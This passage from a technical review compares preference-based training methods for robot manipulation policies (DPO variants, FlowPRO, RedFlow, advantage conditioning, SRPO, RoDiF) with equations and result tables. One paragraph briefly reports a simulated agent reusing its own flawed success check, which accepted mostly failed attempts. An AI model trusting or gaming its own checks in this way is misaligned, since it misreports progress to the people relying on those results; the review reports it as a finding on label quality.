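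The first part depends on the labeller's preference and pushes the two rewards apart. The second part is a regulariser, a term that limits how far training changes the policy. It doesn't depend on the preference and is lowest when $d=0$.

In theory, the loss averages over pairs of all possible behaviours. The regulariser then constrains the probability of every behaviour relative to every other, and since probabilities must sum to one, it reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference. In practice, DPO computes the loss only for the recorded pairs. The regulariser for a single pair still limits changes in the relative probability of its two behaviours, but it has no effect when both become less probable together.

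Since the regulariser needs no labels, Guo and colleagues extend it to unrecorded behaviours. They can't list them all, so they combine them into a single "hyper response" $\mathcal H$, whose probability is whatever the recorded behaviours leave over. They then compare each recorded behaviour with $\mathcal H$ and treat the result as a tie, which means $p=\frac12$. The first part of the loss disappears for a tie, leaving

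$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(\mathcal H)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(\mathcal H)-r(a)\big)\big]$$

Wu and colleagues adapt this to continuous movements. A policy that outputs continuous numbers has zero probability of producing any one exact chunk, so two recorded chunks take nothing away from $\mathcal H$. Its probability is 1 under both the policy and the reference, and its implicit reward is $\beta\log 1=0$. The preference loss for a chosen chunk $a_w$ and a rejected chunk $a_l$, with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, becomes

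$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PRO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;-\sum_{r\in\{r_w,\,r_l\}}\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

The added term is lowest when both rewards are zero and grows as either reward moves away from zero. In the mug example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give rewards of 0.2 and −0.3 and a total loss of 1.88. Log-ratios of −8 and −13 give rewards of −0.8 and −1.3 and a total loss of 2.14, so the two policies no longer have the same loss.

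The term also gives the loss a minimum at finite rewards, which plain DPO lacks when the labels are certain. If both rewards could change freely, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PRO}}$ would be lowest at about +0.75 and −0.75, and moving them further apart would increase the loss.

Wu and colleagues' version is tied less closely to unrecorded behaviours than the original. For text, when the recorded answers become less probable, $\mathcal H$ becomes more probable, and the comparison reflects this shift. For continuous movements, $\mathcal H$ has a reward of zero whatever the policy does, so the term only penalises changes in the prediction error on the two recorded chunks. Other movements stay near the reference only to the extent that the network's predictions for them are linked to its predictions for those chunks.

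The full objective adds ordinary SFT on the chosen chunk:

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac13\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PRO}}+\ell_\theta(s,a_w)$$

When the chosen and rejected chunks are identical, as they are for demonstrations, the gradient of the comparison is zero, but the regulariser still affects training. If the policy already predicts the chunk better than the reference does, the regulariser opposes further imitation, but with these weights it can cancel at most 58% of the SFT gradient. If the policy has become worse than the reference at predicting the chunk, the regulariser adds to the SFT gradient.

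### Each part of the loss on one task

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on one task, after one round of 40 corrections. The robot had to put two cosmetic containers into the slots of a holder, which requires sub-centimetre accuracy. The table shows success rates in per cent, each from 100 attempts. In the last column, the containers started in areas that the original SFT data did not cover.

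| Training loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13 | 5 |
| DPO and SFT | 87 | 70 |
| SFT alone | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and regulariser, no SFT | 88 | 81 |
| Full loss | 94 | 91 |

Plain DPO left the robot almost unable to do the task. Adding SFT prevented this, but the combination did no better than SFT alone. With SFT added, the implicit reward of the chosen actions stayed high, but that of the rejected actions kept falling without limit. Wu and colleagues think this fall still distorts the policy's movements. Their explanation fits the ALFWorld results of Xiong and colleagues, whose agent did worse than its SFT starting point when they removed the SFT term. But it also suggests that an SFT term can leave part of the problem unsolved.

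With the regulariser, the failed attempts became useful. The full loss outperformed SFT by 4 points in familiar positions, which could easily be due to chance, and by 16 points in unfamiliar ones, about three standard errors. SFT imitated the same chosen actions, so the gap is evidence that the failures add something, but most of that evidence comes from unfamiliar positions on a single task. Wu and colleagues suggest that rejected actions help the policy move away from nearby mistakes, which matters more when it has no demonstration to follow.

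The failure was far milder in language models. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with each method and compared its answers with a standard model's on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following. Plain DPO raised Mistral's length-adjusted win rate from 8.7% to 18.4%, and the version with the regulariser raised it to 20.2%. In another of their experiments, plain DPO made a model's answers much longer and worse during training. KTO, the basis of Action Preference Optimization, also more than doubled the length of the answers, so training without preference pairs doesn't guarantee stability.

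### Four two-armed tasks over three rounds

The main experiment used two flow-matching VLAs, π₀ and π₀.₅, and four tasks:

- putting the cosmetic containers into their holder;
- picking up a pen and its cap, then joining them in mid-air;
- plugging a small USB lamp into a power strip held by the other arm, with sub-millimetre accuracy;
- unzipping a soft pencil case, putting a pen inside and zipping it up again.

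Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task, then ran three rounds of correction and training. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each policy in 100 attempts. All figures are average success rates in per cent. "DAgger, mixed batches" trains the model to imitate the corrections but uses the same fixed batch proportions as FlowPRO.

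| Task | Starting model | DAgger | DAgger, mixed batches | Trajectory-level pairs | FlowPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | π₀ | 88 | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| Containers | π₀.₅ | 86 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| Pen and cap | π₀ | 83 | 89 | 94 | 98 |
| Pen and cap | π₀.₅ | 86 | 92 | 93 | 99 |
| USB lamp | π₀ | 80 | 85 | 87 | 92 |
| USB lamp | π₀.₅ | 82 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| Pencil case | π₀ | 83 | 89 | 88 | 93 |
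| Pencil case | π₀.₅ | 85 | 87 | 90 | 93 |

FlowPRO had the highest success rate in every row. It also beat advantage conditioning, which trains the policy with a tag for better actions, by 2 to 7 points. The robot worked faster too. With π₀.₅, it packed the containers in an average of 17 seconds, compared with 30 for DAgger, and the pencil case in 38 seconds, compared with 57.

FlowPRO's average success rate was 11.9 points higher than DAgger's. Changing the batches alone accounts for 5.1 of those points, even though it adds no information about failures. The other 6.8 come from the rest of FlowPRO's training, including its use of rejected actions. Comparing FlowPRO only with ordinary DAgger would have made the preference loss look nearly twice as useful as it was.

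Chance in the test attempts is unlikely to explain such consistent differences. In Wu and colleagues' pooled test across all eight rows, FlowPRO's lead over each competing method has a p-value below 0.001. But the three seeds change only the order of the training data and the network's initial parameters, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another operator or another set of corrections. That variation may matter when a round contains only 30 corrections.

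### Whole attempts or single states

FlowPRO's 3- to 7-point lead over trajectory-level pairs seems to contradict GRAPE, in which Zhang and colleagues report a success rate on a real arm 11 points higher with whole-trajectory pairs than with single-step pairs. They consider the single-step pairs noisier.

One advantage of comparing single states is that an unsolved mistake keeps its own gradient. A trajectory-level loss instead adds up the rewards of all the steps and applies one weight to the sum. If 50 easy steps already separate a successful attempt from a failed one, this weight approaches zero, and training has little effect on the few steps where the arm still makes its mistake. Whole trajectories also take so much memory that Wu and colleagues had to leave out some of the states.

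These advantages matter only if the comparison at each state is correct, which depends on where the step labels come from. In FlowPRO, a person saw the failure, went back to the point where it began and showed a better movement. GRAPE's pipeline has no such corrections. Zhang and colleagues describe their rival method only as DPO on step-level preferences, and labels that an automatic score assigns to single movements could well be as noisy as they suggest.

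The results of Xia and colleagues support this explanation because they include step labels of different quality. For their DPO comparison, they made the rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own predictions, which teaches the policy to avoid movements that it may never make. This gave 37.0% success on the four simulated tasks, compared with 41.5% for trajectory-level pairs. KTO reached 44.5%. It does not compare trajectories, and it takes its labels for single actions from real takeovers, which identify mistakes that the policy does make. The three methods ranked in the same order in the altered scenes. These gaps are small for the number of attempts, and the methods also use different losses, but the pattern agrees with both GRAPE and FlowPRO.

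Wu and colleagues' comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of single-state preferences. They made the test fairer by giving the trajectory-level version FlowPRO's regularised loss instead of GRAPE's original one. But that version's SFT term covers only the corrections, while FlowPRO also imitates the constructed movements that lead back from failed states, so some of the 3 to 7 points may come from these extra examples of recovery. A version of FlowPRO that imitated the constructed movements without comparing them with the failures would help to separate the two effects, but they tested this "SFT alone" version only on the container task, without a trajectory-level version to compare it with.

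### What people still do

FlowPRO needs no reward function, but a human operator does most of what one would do. The operator watches the robot, recognises a coming failure, decides how far to rewind, puts the objects back and demonstrates the correction. Only the rejected half of each real pair comes from the policy. Over three rounds, the operators supplied 90 to 161 corrections per task, with the fewest for the USB task and the most for the pen and cap.

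In a survey of the operators, at least about 80% agreed that the system was physically effortless and easy to learn, but only about 56% agreed that resetting the scene was quick and easy. A person would still have to do the resetting if the other steps were automated, because the robot can retrace its own movements but can't return a dropped pen to its holder. If a task breaks, spills or uses up its materials, resetting the scene may require new ones.

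Wu and colleagues propose a learned failure detector that would trigger the rewind, leaving the person to make the correction. The detector would have to react before the failure changes the scene, because the constructed movements depend on the scene being unchanged. It would also have to recognise subtle mistakes. An unnoticed failure does less harm in FlowPRO, where it produces no pair, than in Action Preference Optimization, where the actions that caused it count as good and training makes them more likely.

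## RedFlow and its rivals: other ways to learn from the same attempts

In FlowPRO, a person corrects the robot's mistakes by demonstrating what it should have done. In *RedFlow*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) look for these corrections in the robot's own recordings. When one attempt goes wrong, another may have done better from almost the same position, and its movement can serve as the correction. The researchers also applied DPO and three other methods to the same rollouts, which tests more directly whether preference training makes the best use of that data.

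### How RedFlow turns a failure into a correction

RedFlow starts with a fixed set of rollouts by a flow-matching policy and prepares them in four steps:

1. Estimate progress: Robo-Dopamine 2.0, a pretrained reward model, judges from the camera images how far the task has advanced at each action chunk.
2. Group: a clustering program puts chunks from different rollouts of a task together if their progress and the arm's position are similar.
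3. Score: each chunk's score is the change in progress around it, plus 0.15 if the attempt succeeded or minus 0.15 if it failed.
4. Correct: for each chunk with a negative score, RedFlow averages the positive-scoring chunks in its group, giving higher scores slightly more weight.

Suppose the gripper moves 1 cm towards the mug and closes short of the handle. Progress falls by 0.02 and the attempt fails, so the chunk scores −0.17. Its group contains three chunks from successful attempts. These chunks scored 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45 and moved the gripper 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 cm. Their weights are 29%, 32% and 39%, so the correction is a movement of about 2 cm.

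RedFlow leaves a chunk uncorrected if it fits into no group or if its group has no positive scores. In three sets of simulated tasks, only 11.6% of the negative chunks received a correction. Average success fell from 72.5% to 61.0% when Yan and colleagues assigned corrections without this filter.

The grouping ignores where the objects are. If the mug stood a centimetre farther away in the failed attempt, the borrowed movement would also stop short. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work if the robot carried it out from that exact state, and treat it as a guide for training.

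Let $A$ be a chunk's score and $w=\sigma(A/3)$. For a recorded chunk $a$ with flow-matching error $\ell_\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=w\,\ell_\theta(s,a)+0.3\,(1-w)\Big[\max\big(0,\;m-\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2\big)+\lVert\hat a-a^*\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\hat a$ is the chunk that the network currently predicts and $a^*$ is the correction. The part outside the brackets imitates the recorded chunk. The bracketed terms apply only to negative chunks. One pushes the prediction away from the bad chunk until their squared distance reaches the margin $m$, and the other pulls it towards the correction, if there is one. The margin prevents the unlimited growth in prediction error that accompanied the failure of plain DPO in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

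With these weights, the push is mild. For the chunk that scored −0.17, imitation has a weight of 0.49 and the push at most 0.15. If that chunk had no correction, the policy would still learn to copy it, but less strongly than it would a good chunk.

### DPO and three other methods on the same rollouts

The main tests use LIBERO's four sets of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned π₀ on 58 demonstrations for the first three sets and 208 for Long, then collected 1,536 rollouts for each set. Every method trained on these rollouts with the same chunk scores:

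- DPO pairs each bad chunk with the good chunk in its group that is closest in progress and arm position.
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates every chunk, with a weight that grows exponentially with its score.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns to predict the future score of an action, keeps its estimates low for actions outside the data, and trains the policy to choose actions with high predictions.
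- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values from recorded actions only, then gives more weight to imitating those that did better than expected.

The table shows success rates in per cent, with 95% intervals for the 500 test attempts on each set.

| Tasks | Before training | DPO | CQL | IQL | AWR | RedFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6 (59.3–67.7) | 66.8 (62.6–70.8) | 70.4 (66.3–74.2) | 71.6 (67.5–75.4) | 71.2 (67.1–75.0) | 75.8 (71.9–79.3) |
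| Object | 61.6 (57.3–65.8) | 64.8 (60.5–68.9) | 63.0 (58.7–67.1) | 63.4 (59.1–67.5) | 66.8 (62.6–70.8) | 70.4 (66.3–74.2) |
| Goal | 48.6 (44.2–53.0) | 51.8 (47.4–56.1) | 52.6 (48.2–56.9) | 55.4 (51.0–59.7) | 57.8 (53.4–62.1) | 71.2 (67.1–75.0) |
| Long | 50.8 (46.4–55.2) | 51.2 (46.8–55.6) | 52.0 (47.6–56.3) | 52.8 (48.4–57.1) | 53.4 (49.0–57.7) | 55.2 (50.8–59.5) |
| Average | 56.2 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 68.2 |

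DPO came last of the five methods, and its average gain of 2.5 points is about 1.6 standard errors. But Yan and colleagues built this baseline themselves, and several of their choices put it at a disadvantage. The two chunks in a pair come from different moments with different camera images, so the normalising term $Z(s)$ doesn't cancel. By RedFlow's count, most bad chunks have no good match, so they can't form pairs. The loss includes SFT on the chosen chunk and a penalty for leaving the reference policy, but not the regulariser that made failures useful in FlowPRO. Its $\beta$ is 0.3, compared with 3.5 in FlowPRO. At the start of training, this gives the push away from a rejected chunk a weight of 0.075, about a quarter of FlowPRO's.

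The AWR baseline isn't much stronger. The good chunks that RedFlow bases its corrections on have an average score of 0.243. AWR gives a chunk with that score a weight of 1.08 and one with a score of −0.243 a weight of 0.92, so it imitates good and bad chunks almost equally.

Yan and colleagues also ran three tasks on a real two-armed robot. They collected 200 rollouts for folding clothes and 100 for each of the other tasks, then tested each policy 100 times per task. The table shows successes out of 100, with 95% intervals.

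| Method | Folding clothes | Sweeping blocks | Clearing a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 (27–46) | 63 (53–72) | 71 (62–79) |
| DPO | 41 (32–51) | 69 (59–77) | 76 (67–83) |
| AWR | 48 (39–58) | 66 (56–75) | 78 (69–85) |
| RedFlow | 67 (57–75) | 73 (64–81) | 84 (76–90) |

DPO succeeded in 186 of 300 attempts and AWR in 192, a difference too small to show which is better here. RedFlow succeeded in 224, and 19 of its 32 extra successes over AWR came from folding clothes.

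### What the failures add

Yan and colleagues removed parts of RedFlow one at a time, which is a more useful test of how much failures help than the comparison with their DPO. The figures are success rates in per cent on three of the LIBERO sets.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted imitation only | 63.8 | 62.8 | 70.4 | 65.7 |
| Imitation and push away from bad chunks | 70.4 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 63.5 |
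| Imitation and corrections | 70.8 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Full loss, low-quality rollouts removed | 71.4 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Full loss, all rollouts | 75.8 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

On average, discarding the low-quality rollouts worked better than keeping them and only pushing the policy away from bad chunks. Keeping them helped once the loss also included corrections, but the type of correction mattered. Using only the nearest good action as the correction gave 62.3%, slightly worse than no correction. The DPO baseline chooses its preferred chunks in much the same way.

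The intervals understate the uncertainty in these results, because each result comes from one training run. Weighted imitation in this table is nearly the same method as AWR in the earlier one, since both imitate every chunk with a weight that barely depends on its score. Their averages on these three sets are close, at 65.7% and 65.3%, but AWR did 7.4 points better on Spatial and 12.6 points worse on Goal. If repeated training runs vary that much, RedFlow's 7-point average lead over weighted imitation could be partly luck. Goal also accounts for more than half of RedFlow's lead over AWR on LIBERO.

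### Advantage conditioning

A policy can also learn from failures by imitating them under a different label. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, do this with advantage conditioning. Their method, RECAP, has three steps:

1. Train a value function, a separate network that estimates from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as having a very large number left.
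2. Compare its estimates 50 steps apart. If it predicts 400 remaining steps and then 320, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of +30.
3. Train the policy to imitate all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. The threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the rollout data counts as positive.

When the robot runs, its input always contains the positive tag. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is

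$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{positive})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{positive}\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Suppose the arm grasps the mug by the rim 60% of the time and by the handle 40% of the time, and 30% of rim grasps and 80% of handle grasps count as positive. With the positive tag, the arm uses the handle in 64% of attempts.

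This resembles the reweighted policy behind DPO, but it weights actions by the probability of a positive tag instead of the exponential of the reward. Unlike DPO, it trains only by imitation, so no loss term pushes predictions away from an action without limit. It also needs no action probabilities, which suits flow-matching policies, and it can use old and new data together without forming pairs.

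Amin and colleagues tested it on long tasks with a two-armed robot. Including the robot's own attempts in training more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a simpler T-shirt task, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly also had two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second. People still judged every attempt and reset the scene.

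They also trained AWR and a version of PPO on the data used for their final T-shirt policy. Advantage conditioning completed far more garments per hour than either. AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO needed a tight limit on each update to stay stable, and it performed poorly as a result. They did not test DPO, though FlowPRO beat advantage conditioning by 2 to 7 points in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

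### A chess task where the robot's own attempts barely helped

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, could not reproduce these gains on a simpler task, in which a small arm must move a chess king between two named squares, such as e4 and a5, without knocking it over. They fine-tuned π₀.₅ on simulated demonstrations and had it attempt new moves in the simulator. They then retrained it from its original weights on both the demonstrations and these attempts.

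The smaller experiment used 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 rollouts by a policy that succeeded 32% of the time. The table shows success in 1,000 test attempts after 79,000 training updates.

| Training data | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9 |
| Plus successful rollouts (filtered behaviour cloning) | 32.9 |
| Plus all rollouts, tags from a value function | 30.0 |
| Plus all rollouts, tags from a value function that had not seen them | 31.3 |
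| Plus all rollouts, tagged by outcome | 29.8 |

The last method tags every frame of a successful attempt as positive and every frame of a failed one as negative. The standard error of a difference is about 2 points, so none of these gains is clear. Filtered behaviour cloning was about 3 points ahead at two intermediate training lengths but not at the longest. In a larger experiment with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 rollouts, outcome tags gave 46%, compared with 48% for demonstrations alone.

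The policy did learn what the tags meant. With outcome tags, it succeeded in 30% of attempts when its input contained the positive tag, 26% with no tag and 24% with the negative tag. Adding the rollouts may have made its average behaviour worse, and the positive tag may have only offset that decline.

The labels were probably too imprecise to do more. In most failures after a grip, the king toppled, which can result from an error of a few millimetres, yet the value function tagged 48% of the frames in failed rollouts as positive. A 3-billion-parameter value function memorised its training attempts and did no better than chance on new ones, so Kripner and Straka used a smaller one.

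They also had a scripted expert take over when an attempt was about to fail. With advantage tags, training on these corrected attempts raised success from 30% to 35% on the harder test but lowered it from 50% to 46% on the easier one. Their version of RECAP omits the original's human corrections and advantage-conditioned pretraining, so it isn't a full replication.

The number of demonstrations may explain why filtered behaviour cloning did so much better in other studies. On LIBERO-10, it added 75 successful rollouts to only 50 demonstrations and raised success by 14 points (PGPG beat it by another 7.3 points). In the chess study, it added about 320 successes to 1,000 demonstrations of the same task. Raising the number of demonstrations there from 1,000 to about 3,200 improved success by 8 points, more than any use of the rollouts did.

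In the same study, one model trained on 10,000 demonstrations scored 29% shortly before the end of training and 60% after a final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero. In any comparison of this kind, a method could therefore appear far better than its rivals because it suits the training schedule, even if it uses failures no better than they do.

### SRPO: scoring failures against successes in the same batch

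The methods described so far learn from a stored set of rollouts, whereas Self-Referential Policy Optimization (SRPO) collects new ones after every update. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed it to give failed attempts partial credit without comparing them to demonstrations.

A successful attempt gets a reward of 1. To score the failures, V-JEPA 2 turns the video of each whole attempt into an embedding. The method clusters the embeddings of the successes in the same batch, so that different ways of doing the task stay separate. The closer a failure is to the nearest cluster, the higher its reward, up to a limit of 0.8. GRPO then compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group and makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable.

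Suppose one attempt succeeds with a reward of 1 and three fail with rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.525, so training reinforces the success and the closest failure, and discourages the other two. With a plain success check, all three failures would score 0 and count as equally bad.

Fei and colleagues started with a version of OpenVLA trained on one demonstration of each LIBERO task. SRPO raised its average success rate from 48.9% to 99.2%, and an offline version of SRPO reached 92.5%. SRPO also learned faster than GRPO with a plain success check, especially on the Long tasks. When they scored failures against 50 expert demonstrations per task instead of the policy's own successes, training on the Object tasks took nearly 1.4 times as many steps and ended at a lower success rate. They think fixed demonstrations become a poor standard once the policy finds its own ways to do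 a task.

The online results required far more rollouts than RedFlow's 1,536. Training took 59 to 219 updates depending on the set of tasks, and the reported batch settings imply 512 rollouts per update, which comes to about 30,000 for Object and 112,000 for Long. At two minutes each, the Object rollouts alone would take one real arm about six weeks of continuous operation. Yan and colleagues found a similar gap on Spatial, where PPO, GRPO and another online method needed 13,312 to 24,576 new rollouts to match RedFlow's 75.8%.

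Fei and colleagues avoided running SRPO online on their real arm because of the risk and the time needed for resets. Instead, they used its progress scores to weight stored demonstrations with AWR, which improved on SFT in five tasks. This supports the scoring method but doesn't test learning from the robot's own failures.

### When a failed attempt is worth keeping

Training on a rejected example seems to help more than discarding it when training also provides a better action for the same situation. In RedFlow, failures helped on average only when combined with corrections, and in FlowPRO they were useful when paired with a person's corrections under a regularised loss. The chess study tagged stretches of behaviour as good or bad but supplied no better movement for the moment the king fell. SRPO doesn't pair failures with better actions either, but it allows new attempts after every update,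 which show whether a change helped.

DPO has practical advantages when new attempts are hard to collect. It trains on stored data, needs no value function and can learn from a ranking even if every attempt failed. It can also work with few attempts, as GRAPE did with 75 on a real arm. Advantage conditioning requires a reliable value function, which is not easy to train, as the chess study shows. Online reinforcement learning is usually feasible only in simulation.

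DPO compares different actions taken from the same state, but a robot's ordinary rollouts rarely contain such pairs. To get them, someone has to rewind the robot, or a program has to find approximate matches and leave most failures unused. AWR and advantage conditioning can use every recorded chunk, and because they train by imitation, they don't push the policy towards untested movements. In Yan and colleagues' LIBERO tests, even an AWR baseline that hardly distinguished good chunks from bad ones did better than DPO.

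None of these studies trains a well-tuned, regularised DPO and its main rivals on the same autonomous rollouts. Applying FlowPRO's loss to RedFlow's matched chunks, with several training runs per method, would show how much of DPO's poor result comes from the preference loss and how much from the way Yan and colleagues set it up.

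## What limits the cases: label quality, coverage and distribution shift

ETO, D²PO, GRAPE, NORA-1.5, PGPG and FlowPRO all train on preferences between behaviours, but their pairs come from different places.

| System | Whose states | Whose actions | Labeller | Do pairs share a state? | Rounds | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Agent's and expert's | Mostly expert's (chosen) and agent's (rejected) | Environment's final reward | Only the starting state | At least three | Simulated, text only |
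| D²PO | Planner's, found by search | Planner's | Simulator and GPT-4o | Yes | One | Simulated |
| GRAPE | Policy's | Policy's | Success check, written cost functions and the policy's own likelihood | Only the starting state | Three in simulation, one on the real arm | Both |
| NORA-1.5 | Demonstrator's | Policy's, proposed but not carried out | World model and distance from the demonstrator's action | Yes | One | Both |
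| PGPG | Policy's and demonstrators' | Policy's and demonstrators' | Progress measured against demonstrations | Rarely | One | Simulated |
| FlowPRO | Policy's and operator's | Operator's or constructed (chosen) and policy's (rejected) | Human operator | Yes, as closely as the operator can restore it | Three | Real |

Only D²PO compares two of the agent's own actions in exactly the same state, reached through the agent's own earlier actions, and it needs a simulator to do this. Each system tested on real hardware meets only some of these conditions, which leaves it more exposed to wrong labels, missing behaviour or unfamiliar states.

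### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a labeller reverses the true order of a pair with probability $e$, whatever the pair contains. Let $m$ be the margin, the implicit reward of the better behaviour minus that of the worse one. The average DPO loss is then

$$L(m)=-(1-e)\log\sigma(m)-e\log\sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(m)=1-e$, which gives

$$m^*=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The best margin is about 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.85 when 30% are wrong, and zero at 50%, when the labels contain no information. If one of ten similar pairs has a wrong label, nine pairs push the margin up and one pushes it down. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their label, so at a margin of 2.2 each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1 and the wrongly labelled one has a weight of 0.9. The nine correct pairs then have a total weight of 0.9, which balances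 the wrong one.

Random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. At the start of training, wrong labels cancel part of the gradient. If the error rate is $e$, a fraction $1-2e$ remains, which is 80% at an error rate of 10% and 40% at 30%. Because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of pairs, compensating for a 30% error rate takes roughly six times as many pairs. A few random errors can help, because with perfect labels no finite margin is optimal. FlowPRO's regulariser sets the best margin at about 1.5, which is where ordinary DPO would settle if 18% of the labels were wrong.

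Systematic errors are worse than scattered ones because the policy learns them. Suppose 1,000 pairs from the mug task include 100 wrong labels. If the errors are scattered, about 90% of the labels are still right for every kind of comparison. But if all 100 favour attempts in which the arm dropped the mug just above the tray, out of the camera's view, then $e$ is close to 1 for those pairs and the best margin is negative. The policy learns to drop the mug, and more data with the same error reinforce this. Similarly, GRAPE's cost functions for task completion left out obstacles, and the resulting policy hit one.

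In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues tried to automate the labelling of a sock-folding robot's attempts. They trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 attempts they had labelled by hand, but it still misjudged 10 to 20% of new examples. One common failure was a Z-shaped fold, which is hard to recognise without depth information. If the classifier accepted Z-folds, the robot would learn to make them. The researchers tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, then gave up on the task.

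General-purpose judges also make many errors. Luo and colleagues cite FailBench, a test of 2,197 real and simulated attempts, in which the best of 13 vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%. Such errors do more harm when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If the policy succeeds half the time, 77% of the attempts that the judge accepts are real successes. If it succeeds 5% of the time, only 15% are, and most "success over failure" pairs compare two failures.

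They also describe a simulated experiment in which an agent saved its own success check and reused it. Of the 699 later attempts that the check accepted, 91% had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs without the check. Three runs can't prove that the check caused the lower success rate, but a systematic error would be expected to have that effect.

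Discarding pairs with close scores, as Luu and colleagues do in PGPG, removes many random errors but leaves fewer pairs. It removes few systematic errors, because these can produce large score differences. Finding a systematic error usually takes an independent check. If 5% of the chosen attempts share a hidden fault, a person who reviews 60 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a minute per recording, the review takes an hour, and someone has to repeat it as the policy's failures change.

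### RoDiF: training on deliberately reversed labels

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) tested a loss for diffusion policies that tolerates wrong labels. Each denoising step adds randomness from a known distribution, so they can add up the log-ratios of the steps instead of relying on prediction errors.

Ordinary DPO adds a separate penalty for every label that the policy contradicts, and each penalty can grow without limit. RoDiF instead counts roughly how many labels the policy agrees with. In the form they use for most of their tests, the loss for $N$ comparisons with margins $m_i$ is approximately

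$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RoDiF}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i)-(1-\gamma)N\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is an estimate of the share of wrong labels. Each $\sigma(m_i)$ acts as a vote, near 1 if the policy agrees with the label and near 0 if it doesn't. With 100 comparisons and $\gamma=0.3$, the loss becomes small once the votes add up to a few more than 70, so the policy can contradict the remaining labels.

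In RoDiF, a wrong label also loses influence as the policy learns to contradict it. The vote's sensitivity to the margin is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to about 0.02 at −4, where the policy firmly contradicts the label. In DPO, the same comparison has a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. However, a correct label also loses influence in RoDiF if the policy becomes confident of the opposite.

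Vatsa and colleagues used five simulated tasks that a robot can complete in several ways. The preferred attempts all used one of these ways, such as passing obstacles on the left. The table shows the percentage of the time that the robot used it.

| Task | Before training | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing blocks | 19.6 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
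| Sorting blocks | 22.8 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Aligning a box | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Stacking blocks | 26.1 | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 |

With 30% of the labels reversed, the policy trained with RoDiF kept much of its improvement on every task, and its completion rate changed by at most 10 points. Ordinary DPO did about as well as RoDiF when all the labels were correct but fell behind as errors increased. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, was much more sensitive to label errors. On the obstacle task, its success rate fell from 43% with correct labels to 10% with a fifth of them reversed.

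RoDiF depends on a reasonable choice of $\gamma$. For the first two tasks, Vatsa and colleagues set it from the known error rate, which a developer with real labels wouldn't have. They used 0.45 throughout for the other three, which is a fairer test. Setting it far too high, at 0.8 when 20% of the labels were wrong, made training ignore useful comparisons.

The reversed labels were probably easier to overcome than real mistakes. For the obstacle task, the researchers paired each of 20 preferred attempts with each of 20 rejected ones and reversed a random selection of the 400 pairs. With 30% reversed, the chance that more than half of a given preferred attempt's 20 pairs are reversed is only about 2%. A labeller who misjudged the attempt itself would get all 20 pairs wrong. No loss can correct an error that most of the relevant labels share. When the researchers reversed more than half the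 labels on the pushing task, the policy switched to the other behaviour, as the formula for the best margin predicts.

### When success–failure pairs run out

Accurate labels are of no use if the attempts contain nothing to compare. A plain success check produces a pair only if the attempts at a task include at least one success and one failure. For $n$ independent attempts at a success rate of $p$, the probability of this is

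$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | Chance of a pair from 5 attempts | Chance of a pair from 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% or 97% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% or 90% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

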